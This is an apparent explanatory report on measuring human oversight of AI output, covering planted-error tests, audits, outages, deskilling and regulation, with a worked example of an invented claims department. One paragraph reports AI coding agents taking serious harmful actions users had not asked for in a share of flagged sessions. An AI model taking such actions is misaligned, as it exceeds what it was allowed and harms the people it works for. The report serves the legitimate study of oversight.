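Reviewers can do far better than this. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, review corrected about 88% of the faulty ones. Part of the reason may be that errors were so common that a reviewer would expect to find one in most notes. Because published catch rates range from 13.6% to about 88%, an organization can't rely on one from another study and has to measure its own.

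### Sixty planted errors in the claims department

Suppose the claims department plants 60 wrong drafts in a month, about three each working day, and its 12 reviewers catch 27 of them.

catch rate = 27 ÷ 60 = 45% (95% confidence interval: about 33% to 58%)

If the AI gets 4% of its 10,000 monthly drafts wrong, reviewers let through 55% of those 400 errors, or 220 a month (confidence interval about 170 to 270). Reviewing the extra drafts takes the team about three hours at its usual 2.9 minutes each, though preparing them will take longer.

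The department can also interpret its override rate. It logged 256 overrides, not counting the planted drafts. At a catch rate of 45%, about 180 of these were justified. The other 76 were needless, or 0.8% of the 9,600 sound drafts.

The estimate of 220 is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose 30 of the 60 planted errors were visible in the draft and the other 30 could be found only by checking the claim file. Reviewers caught 18 of the first group (60%) and nine of the second (30%). If 80% of the AI's real errors require the file, the expected catch rate for real errors is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%, or 36%, and about 256 errors escape. The department should report the catch rate for each kind of error and weight the rates by how often the AI makes each kind.

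Sixty planted errors are too few for finer comparisons. Suppose reviewers caught 17 of the 30 that appeared in their first hour of the day and ten of the 30 that appeared in their second. The drop from 57% to 33% could reflect fatigue, but the margin of error for the difference is about 24 percentage points, so chance can't quite be ruled out. Several months of results would show whether the drop is real. With only five planted errors each, individual reviewers' results are almost useless. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 45% has about a 5% chance of missing all five, so in a team of 12 such reviewers there is nearly a one-in-two chance that at least one will miss all five.

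### Auditing what reviewers accepted

An audit of accepted work does not require planted errors. In the same month, reviewers accepted 9,744 drafts without correcting them. If 220 of these (2.26%) were wrong, specialists who examine a random sample of 400 should find about nine errors.

The specialists should work blind, seeing the draft and the claim file but not who reviewed the draft or what that person decided. Including some drafts that reviewers rejected helps keep the specialists from assuming that a colleague has already approved everything they see. Knowing how a case turned out can also considerably change what a specialist finds. Evans and colleagues report that when radiologists look back at the earlier mammograms of women who turned out to have cancer, estimates of how many cancers the first reader missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the radiologists know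 about the later diagnosis. A specialist who knows that a customer won an appeal will similarly find it easier to see what was wrong with the refusal.

Specialists also need a written definition of an error. Lijo suggests counting anything the task's owner would send back. This excludes matters of taste, as long as the owner doesn't send work back over them.

If the audit finds nine errors in 400 drafts, its result agrees with the planted test but is much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted drafts that are wrong runs from 1.2% to 4.2%, or about 116 to 411 escaped errors a month. The upper figure exceeds the 400 errors the AI is assumed to have made. Examining 1,600 drafts would narrow the range to roughly 160 to 300, but would take 213 hours at eight minutes a draft, compared with 53 hours for 400.

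Calculating a catch rate from the audit result also requires the number of errors the reviewers stopped. The specialists could estimate this by examining the 256 overrides, which would take another 34 hours. If they judged 180 of the overrides justified, adding the estimated 219 errors that escaped would give a total of 399 errors in 10,000 drafts.

catch rate = 180 ÷ (180 + 219) = 45%

The department then has estimates of q, s and f from real drafts, without having to assume an error rate of 4%.

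An audit's sample must be random. Anthropic also had an AI model grade real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The model found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But the sample contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. These percentages can't be used as escape rates for sessions in general, because they leave out any harm in unflagged sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

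Auditors miss errors too, and planting known errors in the audit sample shows how many. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes such a test of an AI system that looks for mistakes in published research papers. The system found 60% of the 90 mistakes that researchers had planted. In 60 unaltered papers, it reported 316 mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. If the insurer's specialists performed the same way, about 7.5 of their nine reported errors would be real, and these would be 60% of the errors present. The sample would then contain about 12.5 errors, and roughly 300 would escape each month instead of 220.

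When two specialists check the same 400 drafts separately, the overlap in their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds seven errors, the other finds six, and four are the same, they have found nine different errors. The second specialist found four of the first one's seven. If she found the same share of all errors, the total is 6 ÷ (4/7), or 10.5, so one or two remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. For errors, the estimate is usually too low because both specialists tend to find the easy ones.

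### When a sample contains no errors

A clean audit doesn't prove that no errors escaped. If a share p of accepted drafts is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After auditing 400 drafts without finding an error, the department can be 95% confident that at most 0.75% of accepted drafts are wrong, which is still up to 73 escaped errors a month. A manager who finds no errors in 50 drafts has learned very little, because the limit is then about 6%, or nearly 600 errors a month. The same rule gives the 352 clean drafts that Lijo requires before an organization stops checking.

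The rule also works for planted errors. If reviewers catch all 60, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, and at that rate they would miss 20 of the 400 real errors. In the study by Ma and colleagues, none of the 20 participants noticed a defect. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 14% for the share of similar professionals who would notice it, or about one in seven.

The 0.75% upper limit on the error rate for a clean sample of 400 assumes that the sample is random and that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, the limit rises to 1.25%, or about 120 drafts a month.

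### When the two methods disagree

Some disagreement between the planted test and the audit is due to chance. If 220 errors escape each month, an audit of 400 drafts will find between four and 15 of them about 95% of the time, and the uncertainty in the planted test widens that range. An audit that finds six or 12 errors is no reason to doubt either result.

Suppose the audit finds 20 errors. That implies about 490 escaped errors a month, more than the 400 the AI is supposed to have made. The AI's error rate may be higher than 4%, which the department can check by examining drafts before review. The planted errors may also have been too easy to catch, or reviewers may have learned to recognize them. Or the specialists may have counted faults that the reviewers had reasonably let pass. A good first step is to compare the 20 errors with the 60 planted ones. If most of the 20 could be caught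 only by opening the claim file and most of the planted ones didn't require that, the audit is probably the better guide to how much is getting through, and the next planted test should include more errors that require opening the file.

An audit that finds only two errors implies that about 49 errors a month get past review and that reviewers catch about 88%, almost twice the rate in the planted test. This could be good news, since the planted errors may have been harder to catch than real ones, or the AI may have improved since the department last measured its error rate. But specialists who work from the same file and habits as the reviewers will overlook the same mistakes. The department should plant a few errors in the audit sample before it accepts the 88% figure. The audit is credible if the specialists catch nearly all of them, but if they catch only half, its result mostly reflects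 their own ability to find errors.

Planted errors and audits can produce similarly reassuring results when both miss the same kind of error. For example, reviewers and auditors might both overlook a missing paragraph about a customer's right to appeal, and the planted errors would not reveal this weakness if none of them were omissions. Because errors found through a complaint, a court case, or some other route got past both reviewers and auditors, they are especially useful as models for the next round of planted errors.

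## What happens when the AI is unavailable

Planted errors and audits show how many of the AI's mistakes get past reviewers, but not how much the work would suffer without the AI. A translation agency that checks every machine-translated sentence would do well in an audit, yet it couldn't meet its deadlines without machine translation. An office that circulates unchecked meeting summaries might do badly in an audit, but losing the tool would barely affect its work.

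To measure dependence, someone has to observe the work without the AI.

### Three ways to observe it

An organization can study an interruption that it didn't choose, such as a service outage, a national ban or the withdrawal of a model. It can also plan a period in which some staff work without AI, or regularly test individuals without it.

| | Interruption | Planned period | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
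| Comparison | affected teams with similar unaffected ones, before and after | randomly chosen teams or weeks with the rest | a person's results with and without AI, and with earlier unaided results |
| Output | items finished during the gap and the catch-up | items finished during the period and the catch-up | items finished in a fixed time |
| Delay | extra days from request to completion | extra days from request to completion | minutes per item |
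| Error rate | audit of items finished without AI | audit of items finished without AI | errors against known answers |
| Tasks dropped | requests that nobody completed | requests that nobody completed, and tasks that staff held back | tasks the person couldn't attempt |
| Time to recover | days until the backlog is gone | days until unaided output stops rising | practice needed to regain the earlier standard |

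Unplanned interruptions to the AI service need no arranging and staff can't prepare for them, but they may coincide with other problems. If the organization plans a period without AI, it can choose teams at random, though staff will know that the period is coming. Tests of individuals working without AI are easy to repeat, but they measure each person's skill, not whether the office could handle its workload. For example, six writers who can each produce a good letter without AI may still be too few to answer all the post that arrives.

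### Outages

AI services fail often enough to provide many natural experiments. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of outages. It includes 709 disruptions since January 2025, across 17 model providers, that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. Their average length was 3.6 hours.

Wu used the registry to study people who run automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger. The ledger records both the release of new programs and trades by existing ones, so he could examine each separately. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of operators releasing a new program fell to 0.67 of its usual level. It was 0.82 on the second day, 0.66 on the third and 1.23 on the fourth. Existing programs kept trading as usual. The operators apparently depended on AI to write programs but not to run them.

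The daily figures give a rough idea of how much work was delayed rather than lost. Over the first three days, releases fell short by 0.85 of a normal day's count, and on the fourth day operators made up 0.23. That leaves a net loss of about 15% over the four days. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 30.6%, so the true loss could be close to zero, and any catching up after the fourth day would reduce it further. The ledger also doesn't record which operators use AI or whether they switched to another provider, so the averages probably include people the outage didn't affect.

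The same study shows why comparing outage days with other days can mislead. Liquidations, in which programs sell the collateral of borrowers whose loans have become too risky, were between 49% and 78% lower during outages than in the comparison periods. This drop may not reflect severe dependence, because liquidations come in bursts when prices move, and in one comparison they were already low before the outages began. Wu leaves the shortfall unexplained. An office that compares an outage day with the same day a week earlier has the same problem and far less data.

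Some workers may hardly need the AI once they have learned from it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down.

Stock markets also record activity closely enough to show the effect of short outages. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, estimates that trading volume among retail investors fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. Singapore Management University reports that a team there found a decline of roughly 10% of average trading volume. Investors who only delayed a trade until ChatGPT came back would also contribute to these declines.

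Figures from providers and users during an outage are much less informative. GitHub (2026) reports that on 9 April 2026, about 84% of requests for new sessions with its Copilot coding agent were delayed, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. This doesn't measure lost work, because a developer whose session started late may have lost that time or spent it on something equally useful. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* takes its headline from a startup founder's claim about an outage in February, which shows how the outage felt to him but isn't a measurement.

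None of these studies measured how the suspensions and pauses of AI models in 2026 affected the organizations that used them. Wu looked at program releases around six announcements that year about AI quotas and access, but there were too few releases to show much. A permanently withdrawn model would be especially worth studying, because users can't simply wait for it to come back.

### Two days without drafts

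The earlier housing association example can show how to separate postponed work from lost work. The association's six writers normally send 150 replies a day using an AI drafting tool. Suppose the tool fails on a Monday morning and returns on Wednesday.

| Day | Expected | Sent | Running shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (no AI) | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Tuesday (no AI) | 150 | 70 | 170 |
| Wednesday | 150 | 180 | 140 |
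| Thursday | 150 | 175 | 115 |
| Friday | 150 | 165 | 100 |
| Next Monday | 150 | 150 | 100 |

The loss is 170 replies, or 57%, if only the two days of the outage are counted, but 100 of 900, or 11%, over all six days. Output has to rise above normal for a while to make up for an outage, so a return to 150 a day doesn't mean the team has caught up. If the daily count usually varies with a standard deviation of 15, a shortfall of up to about 72 replies over six days could be due to chance.

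Someone has to trace the tenants' letters to find out what happened to the 100 missing replies, because the counts don't include that information. Suppose 40 letters are still waiting, the team closed 25 without an answer, and colleagues dealt with the other 35 by phone, which added to their own work. Another 70 replies were sent a few days late, so only 25 of the original 170 were lost. The association should also count the overtime spent catching up and audit the 130 replies sent during the outage, because the writers may have lowered their standard to send that many.

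The loss of 25 replies in the two-day outage greatly understates the effect of a month without the AI, because the writers could catch up only once it was back. At the unaided rate of 65 replies a day, they would send 1,300 replies in a month of 20 working days instead of 3,000.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. If 20 of Monday's replies used drafts that the AI had finished on Friday, the true unaided rate is lower than 65. If some writers spent the morning on other jobs because they expected the tool back within the hour, they could have written more replies. The team also had no fallback prepared. With templates for common questions and a list of letters that can wait, it might manage 100 replies a day. In that case, poor preparation caused 35 of the 85 lost replies each day, and the association could fix that without hiring anyone. It can test this by preparing the templates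 and then scheduling two more days without the tool.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. This let researchers compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who kept access. Two studies of software developers on GitHub came to different conclusions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain in the four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and the four after. They found no overall effect on output, but the chance that an Italian user closed an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the usual 1.4%. Less experienced users became more productive. They were around two percentage points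 more likely to produce something on a given day, compared with an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing them down.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months that included all of Italy's ChatGPT ban. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and pull requests, by 6.4%. It also reduced their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In this study, novices' productivity benefited most from access.

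The length of the study probably explains some of the disagreement. In four days, a developer can finish work already under way or postpone the parts that need help, but over four weeks the difficult parts have to be done. The choice of outcome also matters. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported that developers were 50% less likely to publish a software release in the first two working days of the ban. But that result was for users who listed an organization in their profile, and even among them total activity didn't change. Before it sees the data, an organization should decide which outcomes to compare, or it will be tempted to report the most dramatic one.

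People also found ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky observed a jump in searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's country, and GitHub's Copilot was still available. They therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they probably had little effect on the results. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. They used software that detects AI-written text to confirm that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the ban. Those analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

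If staff switch to another AI during an interruption, the drop in output measures how much the organization depends on one supplier, not how much it depends on AI. Suppose output falls by 12% during an outage, and a survey afterwards shows that 40% of the staff used a different chatbot. If their output didn't fall and they are otherwise similar to their colleagues, output fell by 12% ÷ 0.6, or 20%, among those who worked without AI. The 12% figure is the better estimate of what would happen in another outage at the same supplier, while the 20% figure is better for a security incident that forces the organization to shut off every AI tool.

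The Italian results are weak evidence about dependence today. ChatGPT was less than five months old when the ban began, which left few people time to reorganize their work around it.

### People who won't work without AI

A planned period without AI avoids some of these problems, but only if people agree to take part. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found it increasingly hard to get programmers to agree. In its experiments, experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR began a second in August 2025, more developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they left some tasks off their lists because they might have to do them without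 AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

In the second experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original study and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment are probably those for which AI helps most. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out even a few such tasks can hide the whole effect. If nine tasks take five hours each either way and a tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without, all ten take 47 hours with AI and 65 without, or 38% more. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, AI appears to make no difference.

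Developers' refusals to work without AI are evidence of reliance, but they don't prove that the developers couldn't do the work. People may refuse because working without AI is slow and unpleasant. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, although METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

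An employer can reduce the problem by listing all the work due in a given fortnight before drawing lots to decide which tasks or teams will go without AI. Any listed work still undone at the end counts as postponed or dropped, and the employer should report it along with the output.

Smaller studies show more clearly what people do without AI. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to avoid chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Participants postponed some tasks until the study was over, gave up others, and worked overtime because they had underestimated how long things would take. They also accepted lower quality. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, a change that counting emails would miss. However, some found that colleagues gave better help than the chatbot, and participants felt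 they understood their own work better.

The researchers selected people who scored high on a dependence questionnaire, and six of the ten participants were students, so the study can't show how common these reactions are. Reliance on AI could also affect who took part, as it did on a larger scale for METR. One participant said she wouldn't have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

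In the Australian part of the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that 42% of employees had felt they couldn't complete their work without AI. These employees may have lacked the skill, had a deadline set for work done with AI, or only expected the work to be tedious. A manager would respond with training, more time or nothing, respectively, so the survey answer is more useful as a reason to run a test than as a measure of dependence.

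### Lost skill or lost convenience

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI after its introduction with those from the three months before. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

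That is a large decline for three months, in an outcome that matters to patients. But the colonoscopies were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Patients in the later months may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the season or some other change at the centres may have played a part. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could account only for recorded differences.

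*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
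|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, once the researchers accounted for differences between patients.

The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to the AI's help, then become careful again after they stop using it. If so, a hospital that loses its AI for a morning would see the decline, while one that gave it up permanently might not. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

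The Norwegian study found no significant change, but it could still have missed a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the rate after the AI was removed runs from about 23% to 31%, which doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, and what they learned in that time could have concealed a loss.

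Individual results are even less certain. Six of the 13 Norwegian doctors got worse between the first and last phases and five got better, which is roughly what chance alone might produce. With 100 colonoscopies in each phase and a true detection rate of 30%, a doctor's measured rate could easily differ by 13 percentage points between phases without any change in skill. An organization that tests its staff without AI should therefore look at a team's average before drawing conclusions about individuals.

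For office work, the test could use closed cases for which specialists have already established the right answers. Each quarter, every claims reviewer might decide 12 of them, six with an AI draft and six from the file alone, assigned at random. Errors planted in the drafts test whether the reviewer can find them, and the unaided cases test whether the reviewer can decide without a draft. Testing reviewers before the AI is introduced is especially valuable, because that baseline can't be measured later.

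A poor first result may only mean that someone is out of practice. Suppose a writer took 12 minutes to write a letter before the association had its drafting tool, and now takes 20 minutes without it. If she is back to 13 minutes after three days, with no more errors than before, she had lost only a convenience and some speed, and the association could manage a long outage after a bad first week. If she still needs 20 minutes after a month and keeps misquoting the tenancy rules, she has lost a skill, and the association would have to retrain or replace her.

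Staff who joined after the AI was introduced have no pre-AI performance to compare against. Their unaided scores could stay the same for years and look reassuring, even if they had never been able to do the job alone. The organization should compare them with the standard the work requires, and count how many of its remaining staff meet it.

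## Choosing, combining and protecting the indicators

Unaided tests, planted errors and audits all take hours of skilled work, while a log of overrides takes almost none. But the indicators that take the least work are also the easiest to distort. Most indicators can prove either that people rely on unchecked output or that they don't, but not both. For example, a very short review time can show that an item went unchecked, but no review time is long enough to show that somebody checked it.

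| Indicator | What it measures | What it can prove | What else could explain the result | Cost | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override and approval rates | share of items rejected or accepted | overrides below the AI's error rate: errors escaped | needless overrides; a better AI | very low, but needs an error rate | very easily, by rejecting sound items |
| Edit rate | how much people change | a substantive edit: someone read that part | taste, shortening | low; moderate if people sort the edits | very easily, by rewording |
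| Review time | how long an item waits or stays open | elapsed time too short to read: no check | interruptions; reading on paper | low | easily, by leaving items open |
| Capacity test | review hours against hours needed | a ceiling on the share fully checked | unlogged overtime; quick items | very low | managers can understate the time a check needs |
| Code merged without recorded review | traces of review | a merge seconds after the agent finishes: no human check | silent approval; earlier testing | low | easily, with token comments or a bot |
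| Staff survey | what people recall and admit | an admission: unchecked use probably occurs | vague wording, poor memory | low to moderate | easily, with flattering answers |
| Planted errors | catch rate for chosen errors | a miss: review can let that error through | errors unlike the AI's own | moderate to high | hard for staff if secret; managers can plant easy ones |
| Audit of accepted items | errors that escaped | an error found: at least one escaped | auditors' own misses; disputed definitions | high | managers can pick the sample or narrow the definition |
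| Period without AI | dependence | work left undone for good: dependence at current staffing | poor preparation, other disruptions | high | staff can hold back hard tasks |

The choice of indicator depends mainly on what the organization needs to know. To estimate how many errors reach customers, it needs an audit. Planted errors are better for learning which kinds reviewers miss, and only withdrawing the AI for a period shows how the work would go without it. The log-based indicators are most useful as warnings that show managers where to look first.

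Managers can distort the results as easily as reviewers can, and they often have more reason to. If the head of the claims department decided that a full check takes three minutes rather than eight, the largest possible share of fully checked drafts would rise from 36% to 96% even though the work had not changed. Someone outside the department should therefore set the definitions and draw the samples.

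### Four metrics for AI developers

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies that automate their own AI research. Four of them relate to reliance, and the researchers rate each for feasibility and for sensitivity, meaning how much a company might object to sharing the results.

| Metric | What the company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | staff answers about AI's part in each decision | low to moderate | high |
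| Researcher time allocation | share of time spent on each activity, including review of AI output | moderate | low to moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | defects in sampled AI output, by type of review | low to moderate | moderate to high |
| Permission lists | what AI systems may do, and with what approval | moderate to high | moderate to high |

The survey of high-stakes decisions would cover choices such as launching a training run or releasing a model. Staff would record whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe what oversight it had. A company could add these questions to the form managers already use to approve such decisions. An insurer could do the same for changes to its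 claims rules.

Chan and colleagues list this survey among the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, although they rate its feasibility as only low to moderate in their detailed assessment. The questions are easy to ask, but the company first has to define which decisions are high-stakes and what counts as AI involvement.

They recommend using the metrics together because none of them tracks automation or its effects perfectly and each can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, they would be more concerned if AI use in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI output both rose than if only one did. Even a joint rise could have an innocent explanation, because a company that gives AI more responsibility may also look harder for defects and so find more of them. To rule this out, the company would have to compare outputs from before and after the rise that received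 the same kind of review.

Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics lag behind events. By the time the figures look alarming, a company may have less chance to change course.

### Four figures from the claims department

Suppose the invented claims department collects four figures in the same month. Its override rate has risen from 2.56% to 4%. Reviewers have an average of 2.9 minutes per draft. Ten of the 12 reviewers answer an anonymous survey, and eight of those (80%) say they always check. The reviewers catch 27 of 60 planted errors, or 45%. The AI still gets 4% of its 10,000 drafts wrong.

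Each of the first three figures would mislead a manager who saw it alone. The override rate equals the AI's error rate, so reviewers might seem to be finding every error. The survey suggests that most reviewers check everything, but the review time suggests they can't. With the catch rate, the manager can work out that about 180 of the 400 overrides were justified and 220 were needless, and that reviewers missed 220 errors.

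One explanation fits all four figures. Reviewers fully check 36% of the drafts, which is the most they have time for at eight minutes each, and catch every error in them. They glance at the rest and catch 14% of the errors there:

0.36 × 100% + 0.64 × 14% = 45%

The survey answers fit too, if reviewers count a glance as a check.

This calculation leaves no time for glancing at the other drafts, because 3,600 full checks would use up all the available time. If reviewers spend ten seconds on each of the other drafts, they can fully check about 35% of all drafts and must catch 16% of the errors in the rest. The 14% estimate is also very uncertain. The confidence interval for the planted test runs from 33% to 58%, so the catch rate among the glanced-at drafts could be anywhere from zero to 34%. If a full check finds only 85% of errors, the best estimate of that rate rises to 22.5%.

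At least three other explanations fit about as well.

| Explanation | Drafts fully checked | Catch rate in the rest | What else should then be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone checks some drafts and glances at the others | 36% | 14% | each reviewer has many very short times and some of about eight minutes |
| Everyone spends about 2.9 minutes on every draft | none | 45% | times cluster near three minutes, and reviewers rarely catch errors that need the claim file |
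| Eight reviewers check everything and four rush | 24% | 28% | eight people handle 300 drafts each and four handle 1,900 each |
| Reviewers choose suspicious drafts to check | 20% | 8% | the checked drafts contain 40% of all the AI's errors |

An even spread of 2.9 minutes across reviewers is a serious rival explanation, since Lijo's formula predicted a catch rate of 44% for it. Only the split between eight careful reviewers and four fast ones fits a literal reading of the survey.

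The department can test most of this with records it already has. A count of drafts per reviewer would confirm or rule out the split team, and a chart of review times would show whether they cluster near three minutes. If reviewers caught nine of the 30 planted errors that could be found only by checking the claim file, as in the earlier breakdown, they probably didn't spend 2.9 minutes on every draft, because even the fastest careful comparison with the file took four minutes.

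It is harder to tell whether reviewers fully check the right drafts, because review times would look similar either way. Specialists would have to look for errors in the AI's original drafts, both those that reviewers fully checked and those they didn't. If reviewers are choosing well, about 8% of the fully checked drafts and 3% of the others should contain errors. Detecting that difference reliably takes around 325 drafts from each group, or 87 hours of work.

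In all four cases 220 errors escape, but the remedies differ. A department whose reviewers all lack time needs more hours or fewer drafts. A department where four people rush through 1,900 drafts each should start by sharing out the work differently. If reviewers already choose their checks well, making everyone spend equal time on every draft would probably make things worse.

### When an indicator becomes a target

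According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose the head of claims takes a low override rate as a sign of carelessness and demands a rate of 6%. Reviewers can comply by rejecting another 200 sound drafts over their wording. This raises the false override rate from 2.3% to 4.4% without reducing the number of escaped errors. Rewriting those drafts at ten minutes each takes 33 hours, which would have been enough for 250 full checks. The quota could therefore let more errors through.

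A minimum review time can do similar damage. A three-minute minimum for 10,000 drafts would require 500 hours, but the team has only 480. Reviewers could satisfy the rule by opening several drafts at once and letting the clocks run. Those who followed it honestly would have no time left for eight-minute checks.

Productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output also undermine oversight, according to Gaube and colleagues. If an insurer pays a bonus for drafts cleared per hour, for example, its catch rate is likely to fall.

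Even a sensible rule of thumb can become a bad target. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This is reasonable in the claims department, where each reviewer handles about 833 drafts a month and around 33 of them are wrong. But if only one draft in a thousand were wrong, a reviewer would have a 43% chance of seeing no errors all month. In such a month, a perfect reviewer would have nothing to override, and the rule would encourage her to invent an error.

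The best protection is to pair each indicator with another that gets worse when people game the first. For example, the department should report the catch rate with the false override rate, which rises if reviewers reject everything that looks odd. If the override rate jumps after a manager mentions it in a meeting and the catch rate doesn't change, reviewers are probably making the extra overrides to look careful.

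*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and that the organization track how often they do so and how often their judgments differ from the AI's. A recorded judgment is harder to fake than a click or an open screen, though a reviewer in a hurry could still enter a guess.

Finally, an organization can keep the indicators out of decisions about pay and promotion. If it uses them instead to set workloads and improve access to files, reviewers have much less reason to distort them.

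### Monitoring the reviewers

Logs of how employees review AI output also record how those employees work. Chan and colleagues expect staff to have privacy concerns about time-tracking software, and suggest that companies share some metrics only with selected outsiders, such as auditors. Data protection law in the EU and UK requires employers to collect no more personal data than they need. In Germany, works councils also have a say in introducing technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

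The claims department can justify logging whether anyone opened the claim file before approving a draft. Recording reviewers' screens is harder to justify, because it isn't needed and would also capture private messages and customers' details. The department can report results by team and delete individual records after each quarter. This loses little, since a handful of planted errors is too few to rank individual reviewers reliably.

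Sometimes an employer will have to look at one person's records, for example if a reviewer approves 400 drafts in a minute. The employer should agree with staff beforehand when this may happen and who may look. It should also give the reviewer a chance to explain, because she might have read the drafts on paper and then approved them as a batch.

An employer could also end up making unchecked automated decisions about its own reviewers. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, gives the example of an algorithm that sets a factory worker's pay from predictions of their productivity, which is a solely automated decision. In another example, a manager reviews clocking-in data before deciding to warn an employee about lateness, which counts as meaningful human involvement. Software that automatically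 cut a reviewer's bonus for fast approvals would be much closer to the first example.

Restraint is also practical, because reviewers who expect punishment will hide mistakes that the department could have used in its next planted test. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) stresses that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI.

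### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems can do so effectively, can intervene or stop them, and can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. The Act sets no minimum catch rate or review time. The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

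The UK regulator's draft is more specific about individual decisions. If a decision significantly affects someone, human involvement counts as meaningful only if a person reviews the decision before it takes effect and can change it. The ICO also expects the reviewer to have suitable training and to consider the data behind the decision. These conditions apply to every such decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organization should also record how the reviewer was involved. The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator planned to publish the final guidance that summer and that a statutory code was unlikely to take effect before 2027.

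The claims department would have trouble meeting this standard. The ICO lists the denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant, and the department has time to fully check at most 36% of its drafts. It probably couldn't show meaningful human involvement in the rest. UK law has no general ban on automated decisions, but the insurer would have to tell customers about any such decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a person intervene.

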